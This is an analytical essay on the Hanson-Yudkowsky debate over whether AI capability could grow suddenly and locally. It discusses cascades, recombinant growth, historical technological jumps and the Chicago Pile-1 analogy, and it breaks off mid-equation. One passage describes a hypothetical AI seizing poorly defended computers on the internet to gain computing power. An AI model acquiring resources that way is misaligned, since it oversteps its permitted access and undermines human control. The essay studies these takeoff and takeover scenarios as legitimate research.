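# Recursion, cascades and insight as mechanisms of accelerating capability gain

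## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems so effectively that their capabilities grow faster and faster. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether this could happen suddenly and within a single project. Yudkowsky named several distinct mechanisms that might produce a sudden gain.

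Yudkowsky credited the basic idea to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good had already written of an "explosion" in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). The 1965 passage gives no time scale and doesn't specify whether one machine, one laboratory or a whole industry would do the designing.

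### Fast and local

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It collects their posts and a transcript of an in-person debate. According to LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, that debate took place at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014.

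Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent. Both saw two feasible routes to it: hand-written programs, and emulations, which are computer models that copy a particular human brain from a detailed scan. Hanson expected emulations to come first, while Yudkowsky expected hand-written programs. Their largest disagreement, as Hanson saw it, was over the chance that a single hand-written program would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

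Yudkowsky called this event FOOM and described it as "fast" and "local". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that the gain would stay inside one system or project, which would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

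Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold even if a FOOM took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

They also had different amounts of growth in mind. Hanson guessed that taking over the world in a week would require capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right. He pictured programmers spending some number of years pushing the AI up to a critical point. It would then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and would gain more after that.

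### What Hanson expected instead

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood very early that computer tools could help build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small AI team should fare differently.

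This did not make him a gradualist. *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson published in IEEE Spectrum a few months earlier (2008), divides human history into eras, each with its own steady rate of growth. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and industrial output doubles about every 15 years. Each new era therefore grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson wrote that if the pattern held once more, the world economy would double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by these ratios gives a slower doubling time of about three weeks to three months.) He thought the most likely cause was machines able to do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. During the debate he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern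 would not continue roughly as it had.

So Hanson, too, expected a very sharp acceleration, but one shared by a whole economy. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a huge improvement to one of them usually improves the tractor only a little. An economy has far more parts, so it should improve even more smoothly. Late in the debate, he asked readers to imagine many AI developers who sell to real customers, follow common standards and share much of what their systems know. The AI sector might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting vastly ahead of the rest.

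### Yudkowsky's list

On 24 and 25 November 2008, Yudkowsky listed five sources of discontinuity (reasons why capability might jump), and called the list "somewhat ad hoc". The first three appear in Yudkowsky (2008), *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

In a cascade, one advance makes a different advance possible, which makes another possible. For example, someone who learns to read can follow a manual to repair an old bicycle, and the bicycle lets them take a job across town. Cascades are hard to predict because each step differs from the last.

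A cycle is a repeatable process whose output becomes its next input. A baker who saves part of each batch of sourdough to raise the next is running a cycle. Yudkowsky treated cycles as very regular cascades, and his main example was the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that can split others.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. A child who understands how to carry digits can add any two numbers without memorising each sum. Yudkowsky's example was calculus, which made many physics problems easier at once.

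In recursion, a system's output improves the machinery that does the improving. Everyday life has only partial examples. A machinist can use a lathe to cut a more accurate screw for the same lathe, but this doesn't improve the machinist's brain, which did the designing. Yudkowsky thought recursion was the most difficult item on the list because people have so little experience of redesigning their own brains.

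The fifth item was "magic", Yudkowsky's term for abilities that less capable minds did not predict. A cat that hides from its travelling box, for example, does not know that its owner can phone a vet who makes home visits. Yudkowsky noted that Victorians imagining the future would have talked of flying machines and gigantic engines, but not of nanotechnology.

A week later he added two more. One was roughness, his term for a search space in which improvements are unevenly spread, so that a long stretch of easy ones can give way to hard ones, or the reverse. For example, people learning a language often progress quickly in the first months and then plateau.

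The other was a resource overhang, a large stock of resources that becomes available all at once, as when a hobby carpenter inherits a fully equipped workshop. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that it would need fifty more years to make the changes it already had in mind. If it then took over the poorly defended computers on the internet, it would gain vastly more computing power without first becoming any smarter.

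### Five levels and a bridge

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of any piece of work into five levels to show where an improvement acts. He admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary.

The object level is the specific problem of building the bridge across its river. The engineers draw on knowledge, such as how gravity works and how much weight steel can support. People gained that knowledge through metaknowledge, which is knowledge about how to find things out, mainly science and mathematics. All of this runs on the cognitive level, the neural circuitry that lets an engineer see a drawing or imagine a load. The engineer cannot observe how this circuitry works. The metacognitive level is whatever built the circuitry, which for humans is natural selection.

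Changes closer to the metacognitive end have wider effects. A better design for one bridge helps one town. A more accurate figure for the strength of steel helps every later bridge, and a better method of testing materials improves many such figures. A better brain would improve the designs, the figures and the testing methods.

Programmers at first play the role for an AI that natural selection played for humans. Yudkowsky imagined asking the AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. Its object-level work then changes its cognitive level, and it has begun to do its programmers' job. Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for this kind of case, and complained that many people applied it to any invention that helps with later inventions.

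His claim that this would be new in history rests on what he called a protected level. He used "optimizing" to mean searching a large space of possible designs for the rare good ones. The protected level is the part of an optimizing process that does the searching and that the results leave unchanged. Natural selection produced the cat, a very complex animal, through a simple routine of mutation, reproduction and selection, and cats did not change that routine. There were a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which evolved like any other trait but changed selection itself by mixing the genes of two parents.

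The human brain has been similarly protected from change. People used it to invent farming, writing and science, but it still has the same main parts as the brains of the first farmers. Science teaches people how to think without rewiring their brains. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would still run on fixed machine code and under fixed laws of physics. Yudkowsky accepted that these were protected in a sense, but argued that they would not be doing the optimizing.

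Hanson tried to test this against history. If changes to the protected level matter most, he reasoned, the largest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He took five main events from the fossil record and found that none belonged in the first group and perhaps two in the second. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

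Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in how quickly new designs arise and had not meant to predict growth in population or output. New designs can arise without such growth. For example, if a new kind of wolf burns 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, the land may end up supporting fewer wolves. The reply is fair, but nobody in the debate had a measure of the speed of design, whereas Hanson's eras can be checked against estimates of population and output. Hanson said he could not see how Yudkowsky could be confident in abstractions that he could not connect to the historical record.

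### Three shapes of growth

Yudkowsky used a bond to show why it matters whether output feeds back into the process that made it. If the owner of a $100 bond paying 10% interest puts each year's $10 in a drawer, the total grows linearly, by the same amount each year. If the owner reinvests the interest at the same rate, the total grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. For growth to be faster than exponential, the percentage itself has to rise, as it would if the owner reinvested at a bank whose interest rate increased in proportion to the balance, such as 10% on $100 and 20% on $200.

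| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 | $150 | $161 | $180 |
| 10 | $200 | $259 | $613 |
| 15 | $250 | $418 | about $1.6 million |

The second owner's money doubles about every seven years. The third owner waits nearly six years for the first doubling, about three for the next and less than two for the one after. If the bank paid interest continuously instead of once a year, the formula would give an infinite balance at year ten. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a curve like this can only describe a process until it reaches some limit. The early rows also look much alike, so it would be hard to tell the second account from the third with only five years of records.

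Hanson saw history as a series of exponentials, with rare jumps to a shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky thought that roughly constant pressure from natural selection had improved brains at a linear or slightly accelerating rate, and that roughly constant brains had then expanded knowledge exponentially or a little faster. He argued that an AI that improved its own cognitive level should either stall almost at once or far exceed any human pace, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because anyone can get growth to infinity on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. He wrote that real economies contain dozens of such factors and still usually grow exponentially.

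## Can a cascade speed up progress when the improver stays the same?

In a cascade, progress can speed up even if the improver gets no smarter and works no harder, because one advance makes a different one possible, and the second may matter more than the first.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives two cases, one of which is the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors. An ape that lives in a group gains by guessing what the others will do. In Yudkowsky's chain, better guesses about others led to a better understanding of oneself, which supported nested thoughts (such as "she thinks that I am hungry"), which made language possible. Language led to politics, where outwitting rivals was an advantage, and people then began to prefer witty mates. He offered this as a guess, since there is little fossil evidence for the order of events. His main point was that "walking at a constant rate,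 we fell up the stairs", meaning that natural selection had not sped up, but a series of useful changes happened to lie close together.

The other case starts with farming. Farmers stay in one place and harvest at regular times, so they trade with one another repeatedly. Repeated trade creates debts, creditors want records, and records developed into writing. Farming also produced surpluses that fed cities, where some people could specialise. Yudkowsky thought specialisation did more for the growth of knowledge than the hundredfold rise in population that farming allowed.

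Neither case keeps the improver perfectly constant. In the first chain, politics strengthened selection for cleverness. Yudkowsky accepted later in the debate that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger in the human line, though nowhere near a thousand times stronger. In the second chain, human brains stayed much the same, but there were many more of them. An invented example can separate the cascade from these other changes.

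### A workshop that never improves

Suppose that a pottery workshop tests 100 new glazes every year and never gets any better at choosing them. Each working glaze that shares an ingredient or a firing method with the next one adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a trial succeeds. The workshop begins with one good glaze, and for a while every new glaze shares one of these with all the earlier ones. After the eleventh, the glazes left to find have little in common.

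| Next success | Earlier successes adjoining it | Chance per trial | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.2% | 5 years |
| 6th | 5 | 0.5% | 2 years |
| 11th | 10 | 1% | 1 year |
| 12th | 2 | 0.2% | 5 years |
| 13th | 1 | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 14th | 0 | 0% | never |

The first five new glazes take about 23 years on average, and the next five take about six and a half. The potters still run 100 trials a year, though an observer who saw only the number of successes might conclude that they had become much more skilled. As the neighbours run out, discoveries slow and then stop, which the observer could not have predicted from the first eleven successes.

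Whether a cascade grows linearly, exponentially or faster therefore depends on how its successes are related. If every success adjoins all later ones, the number of successes grows roughly exponentially, and here it would double about every seven years. If each success adjoins only the next one, growth is linear, with one new glaze every ten years. If every pair of earlier successes counts as a neighbour, growth is faster than exponential. The potters behave the same way in all three cases, and only the relations between the glazes differ.

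In June 2008, Yudkowsky similarly described a search that leaps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". He thought ideas cascade more easily than genetic changes, because people deliberately look near a good idea for others like it.

### Hanson's test of history

The June 2008 post prompted Hanson to test whether changes to the protected level, the part of the process that does the searching, had caused the great accelerations of the past. He looked at the fossil record and at human history. On Yudkowsky's view, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but as far as Hanson could tell, all three had raised them by similar amounts. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted the exchange in their book.

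Hanson's figures came from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, the doubling times for hunting and farming were close to those in his later IEEE Spectrum article, but the one for industry was 6.3 years instead of 15, because he thought the shift to industry was still under way. Before humans, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years. Growth was thus roughly 150 times as fast under hunting as it had been for animal brains, 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 140 times as fast under industry as under farming.

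The early data behind these regular-looking ratios are thin. The whole series has 54 points, and the older ones are population estimates that the economist Brad De Long converted into output by assuming a simple link between population growth and income per person. The first ratio also compares an economy with the size of animal brains. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) found that archaeological evidence is too coarse to detect the growth rates that researchers observe in living and historical groups. The hunting figure, a doubling every 224,000 years, is therefore an average over a very long period and could hide many booms and collapses.

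Hanson also disputed the causes. He thought farming had led to writing, not the reverse, and that farming more plausibly began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live off the land around one settlement. He guessed that industry took off when networks of specialists formed, which required a larger and denser economy than before.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. He then set out how he would fit it in:

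1. Evolution gave humans language, long-range planning and a general grasp of cause and effect.
2. People noticed that sowing seeds makes plants grow, and told their friends and children.
3. Some regions went from well-fed hunter-gatherers to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, so many more people were solving problems, perhaps slightly less well.
4. Farmers grew surpluses, tax collectors took them, and governments, cities and specialised professions followed.
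5. People in the cities invented writing.

This account puts writing last, as Hanson had said it should. He asked what was then left of the original claim. If changes to the protected level did not cause past speed-ups, why expect such a change to cause a future one?

That objection is a good one against Yudkowsky's reading of history, but not against cascades. Hanson's own explanation of farming is close to a cascade, since many small discoveries about plants and animals eventually made a new way of life possible. Both men describe a large acceleration that began without the human brain being redesigned.

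### New ideas from old ones

The economics paper *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models a cascade mathematically. In the model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to make new ones. Every successful combination joins the stock of ideas and can be combined again.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. The number of ways to choose three ideas from N is N! / (3!(N − 3)!), which equals N(N − 1)(N − 2) / 6. Ten ideas give 120 combinations, 20 give 1,140 and 40 give 9,880. For large N, doubling N gives about eight times as many combinations.

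Most combinations of ideas are worthless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly compared them to chicken ice cream. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model, assumes that 1% of all pairs of ideas are useful and that researchers test every pair. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas contain 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for several rounds, but the number of pairs to test then jumps from 1.6 million in round five to 153 million in round six.

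At that point the researchers become the limit. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for about 21 million tests. Once there are more combinations than anyone can test, adding more makes no difference, and growth depends on how fast research resources grow. In Weitzman's model, growth usually settles into a steady exponential, but it can stop if ideas become harder to combine or accelerate toward infinity if they become easier.

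In other versions of the model, as with the glazes, the shape of growth depends on what the modeller assumes about neighbours. *The TAP equation* (2022) analyses a formula that counts every group of two or more existing objects and can grow much faster than exponentially. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses a continuous form of this formula to derive a curve that becomes infinite at a particular date. It also describes work in which objects lose influence as they age, which in some cases prevents growth from becoming infinite.

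Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over recombinant growth in December 2008. Yudkowsky had been reading economic papers that counted the possible combinations of three ideas. The papers also said that there would always be far more ideas than people could explore, so the number of explorers determined the pace of growth. He objected that only this last claim contributed to the explanation. Any theory with more ideas than explorers would fit the historical data equally well, so the data had not tested the formula for combinations. He added that nobody had observed ideas recombining, and that anyone who tried to build an AI on this principle would soon find out how little it explained.

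Hanson argued that a model with unrealistic parts could still be more trustworthy than abstractions Yudkowsky had worked out alone, because hundreds of economists had spent decades checking such models against data and against each other. Yudkowsky replied that the theory might be fine for an economy that spends the usual share of its income on research, but that the untested part would matter in asking what happens when research becomes much cheaper.

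The growth economist Jones (2022) agrees with the narrow point, writing in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in determining the growth rate in Weitzman's model. Jones proposes a repair in which each ingredient is either in or out of a recipe, so every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. Because excellent recipes are extremely rare, doubling the number of recipes improves the best one by only a fixed amount in the simplest case. If the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. Growth stays steady because the rarity of good recipes offsets the explosion in combinations.

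This version makes a testable prediction. In Jones's model, steady growth requires a rising number of valuable ideas each year, whereas in an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum a constant number is enough. Jones points out that yearly counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially. This support is fairly weak, since the counts also depend on how readily people file patents and publish papers.

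Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, has since measured recombination more directly by splitting patented anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the standard chemical building blocks of a molecule. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined groups that earlier drugs had used, while 13% introduced a new group. When Teng removed recombination from a growth model fitted to these data, growth fell by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. Recombination is therefore common in at least one class of drugs, which is an answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had watched it happen, but this doesn't establish that useful ideas multiply as fast as the formula for combinations implies.

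*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds AI to the model and places ideas in a network where unrelated fields lie far apart. When researchers combined physics and economics, for example, the new field of econophysics opened shorter routes between the two. In the model, AI at first helps firms combine more distant ideas. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms return to nearby ideas, and under full automation the distance falls to zero. That last result follows directly from the assumption that AI's power in research is a term for the share of tasks AI does multiplied by a term for the share left to people. The product is zero when people do nothing.

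### How often have technologies jumped?

If cascades were common and steep, the records of past technologies should show sudden rises. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for such rises to judge whether AI might produce one. AI Impacts last substantially revised the findings in 2020.

The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public to find inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data. They expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the researchers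 judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years across 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a rough upper limit because its researchers sought out trends that had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It estimated that about four of the 50 would pass the stricter test, and suggested that even this might be too high.

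*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines the ten events and their likely causes. Several involved a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, and the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was similar, because an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. The first two transatlantic telegraph cables replaced ships that took over a week to carry a message.

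Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy and on enormous spending. Explosives had improved about fourfold per unit of weight in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful as the best of them. The George Washington Bridge owed its length partly to a new theory of bridge design. The steamship *Great Eastern* and Germany's Paris Gun were closer to extravagances. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

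The remaining two look most like cascades. Before 1986, physicists had raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) by about 0.4 degrees a year. That year they found a superconductor in an unexpected family of ceramics. Within a year a related material worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, about 60 degrees higher than the first, and others soon followed. The trend data cover temperatures but not the number of physicists searching, so we can't use them to separate the effect of promising related materials from that of extra effort.

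The other is the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, built around 2650 BC. Before it, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. Djoser's pyramid reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century its successors had reached 146.5 metres, a height nobody exceeded for nearly four thousand years.

As in these two cases, a jump often came with a lasting or temporary change in the rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards, although the pyramids show that such progress may not last.

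Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped by as much as ten years, though Grace noted that two is a small number of trends. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and in 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

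## How far does the nuclear chain reaction analogy hold?

A cycle, unlike a cascade, repeats the same step, so two numbers describe most of its behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people receive a chain letter and each passes it to an average of 0.9 others. This average is the multiplication factor, k. The next round reaches 900 people, the one after that 810, and the letter dies out after reaching about 10,000 in all. If k is 1.1 instead, the tenth new round reaches about 2,600 people and the letter keeps spreading. The other number is the generation time, the time one round takes. With the same k, the letter spreads much faster by email than by post.

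Yudkowsky based his chain reaction analogy on Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

### Chicago Pile-1

The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which are small uncharged particles. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split another uranium atom. Here k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so each new layer raised k. Control rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

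According to Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod a little at a time. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where he had predicted. At 3:25 pm he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, with k at 1.0006.

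Yudkowsky wanted to show that a very regular process can still change abruptly. Adding one more layer or withdrawing another foot of control rod barely changes the pile's construction, but it can move k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

The historical sources support most of this account. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, put the critical point at about layer 56 and k at about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* gives the same starting time and the same 28 minutes, although Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile was critical for only 4.5 minutes. The doubling time is less certain. Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled about every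 minute with the cadmium fully out, but also that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. If he meant the time to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), the intensity would have doubled in about 83 seconds. Yudkowsky's doubling time of two minutes is therefore somewhat long, but not by enough to affect his argument.

His account leaves out how clearly measurements signalled the threshold in advance. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, and a pile multiplies these even when k is below 1. Each one leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and every morning they measured its radioactivity. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading, because the result would fall to zero at the critical point.

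| Layers | Foil count per minute | Radius squared (cm²) ÷ count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the last-column figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56. Even a line through the figures for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53, so the team could have made a fair estimate by layer 45, with a dozen layers still to add.

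Earlier predictions had been less accurate. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Experiments on smaller stacks had given values of k that Fermi thought were too low by 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the margin by which k exceeded 1 in the finished pile. Without the daily measurements, the builders could have passed the threshold without knowing it.

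### Why the pile grew slowly

At a k of 1.0006, the neutron count doubles in about 1,155 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). If doubling took two minutes, each generation lasted about 0.1 seconds. This is surprisingly long, because a neutron released at the moment an atom splits usually takes far less than a thousandth of a second to split another.

This happens because a few neutrons arrive late. About 0.65% come from the radioactive fragments of split atoms, on average 12.5 seconds after the atoms split. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and the rest prompt neutrons. In a worked example from the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, prompt neutrons have a generation time of 0.00005 seconds. The average over both kinds is 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.081 seconds. With that generation time and Fermi's k, the count would double every 94 seconds,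 close to what he observed.

The few delayed neutrons can set the pace only because the reaction cannot continue without them. At a total k of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a k of about 0.994, so a chain made only of prompt neutrons dies out. Once total k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain growth by themselves, and the delayed neutrons no longer limit its speed.

The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, gives the formula for growth when delayed neutrons play no part. If a reactor starts with n₀ neutrons and the generation time is l, the number after t seconds is

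n(t) = n₀ e^((k − 1)t / l).

With k at 1.012 and a generation time of 0.00006 seconds, the count rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second.

Whether growth happens at all depends on k, while its speed depends largely on the generation time. Fermi took the pile past k = 1, where growth was slow enough for people to watch and stop. He kept it below a second threshold, k = 1.0065, above which growth would have been too fast for anyone to react.

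This weakens Yudkowsky's joke about the students. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. The pile's output peaked at half a watt that day. If k had stayed the same and the output had kept doubling every one or two minutes, it would have taken roughly 20 to 40 minutes to get from there to a megawatt. The pile had no shielding or cooling, so leaving it unattended would have been dangerous, but anyone watching the counter would have had time to push a rod back in.

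A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used the same distinction to restate the debate. In the commenter's reading, Hanson perhaps thought that people would still have time to put the rods back if k turned out higher than expected, while Yudkowsky seemed to think that Fermi had built something close to a bomb, so a small error would be fatal. The argument for a gain within weeks requires something like the second threshold, and k above 1 is not enough.

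### Where AI research differs from a pile

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, partly because every splitting uranium atom does much the same thing, while nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. A compiler that has optimised its own code, for example, gains almost nothing from doing so again. He therefore did not expect an AI to grow as smoothly or predictably as a nuclear pile. He suggested looking at the process as a whole and asking how many further improvements an average improvement leads to.

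That average is hard to define. One change might make a program 30% faster and the next only 0.1% faster, so a simple count of improvements would mean little. Yudkowsky thought economists preferred to study cycles that repeat exactly, such as turning one potato and an hour's work into a potato clock that sells for two potatoes. He wrote that they rarely measured how many discoveries it takes to produce another, but withdrew the remark after Hanson and others pointed him to endogenous growth theory, a large literature on this question.

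A pile also uses up very little of its fuel in half an hour, so k stays nearly constant, whereas research uses up its easiest ideas first. Suppose that 100 improvements to an AI lead to 150 more, a k of 1.5, and that k then falls by 0.1 with every round. The number of new improvements rises to 360 in the sixth round, stays there for one more, and then declines to nothing. The total is about 2,700 improvements, including the original 100, which may or may not be enough to transform the world. Knowing that k began above 1 is therefore not enough to predict how far the process goes. k could also rise for a time, because new ideas can open up further easy improvements, as in a cascade.

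The comparison works best for delays. An AI might rewrite code in seconds, but a new model needs a training run that can take months, and some ideas need long experiments to test. If progress depends on these slow steps, they will set the pace even if they are a small share of all the steps, as the delayed neutrons did in the pile. If quick changes to code could sustain improvement by themselves, the pace could increase very suddenly. The pile shows that a physical system can change this way, but it gives no reason to think that AI research has a second threshold of this kind.

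Fermi's greatest advantage was that he could predict when the pile would reach the threshold. He knew how neutrons behave, he could use foil counts to measure the multiplication factor k indirectly while it was still below 1, and he could add one layer at a time. No AI laboratory has an equivalent measurement for its own research.

### Who was in Fermi's position?

One reader of Yudkowsky's post, whom others called Tyrrell, thought the story counted against Yudkowsky. Fermi had used a well-tested model to make a precise prediction. In Tyrrell's view, it was Hanson who had an established body of theory in the debate, and he used it to argue that Yudkowsky's scenario was very unlikely. Yudkowsky was more like someone warning Fermi that an unexpected event at layer 33 might upset his calculations. Tyrrell thought such a critic should point to a particular error in the model.

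Another commenter replied that Fermi had described an exact mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a handful of historical events. The commenter also noted that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical model either. Hanson agreed that growth theory was far less precise than the physics of fission, but said it was at least as well thought out as Yudkowsky's theories, and the commenter conceded this. Tyrrell also accepted that the comparison was poor. Unlike Fermi, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a measured quantity that would show how near the threshold was.

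A more basic objection is that AI research may have no important threshold at k = 1. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) defended Yudkowsky's long interest in the subject. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano criticised the language of criticality thresholds and of "sparking" a FOOM in Yudkowsky's later writing. He thought this language relied on an assumption that Yudkowsky had never properly argued for.

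Christiano thought Yudkowsky pictured early AI systems improving some parts of their own design and then running into diminishing returns, because people still have to do the rest. In this picture, a single innovation then lets the AI improve enough of the parts to keep going without people, and progress becomes extremely fast compared with human research. Christiano himself expected people and AI systems to share the work for years, with AI gradually taking over more of it. On his view, k is above 1 well before any takeoff, and progress starts slowly but accelerates. In terms of the pile, the reaction is already running with a long generation time, and people can forecast its future speed from its present speed.

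Soares replied that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. He still expected sudden jumps but did not think they depended on self-improvement. The concession matters for the analogy because such a jump would not need a cycle with k above 1.

### A model of the threshold

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) replaces the loose analogy with equations. Its model covers a whole research system, including the people, computers and tests as well as the AI. The model measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. If the cost of every task halves, x rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. This avoids counting improvements of different sizes.

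The rate of progress has three parts:

dx/dt = b(t) · f(x(t)) · e^(Φ(x(t − τ), t)).

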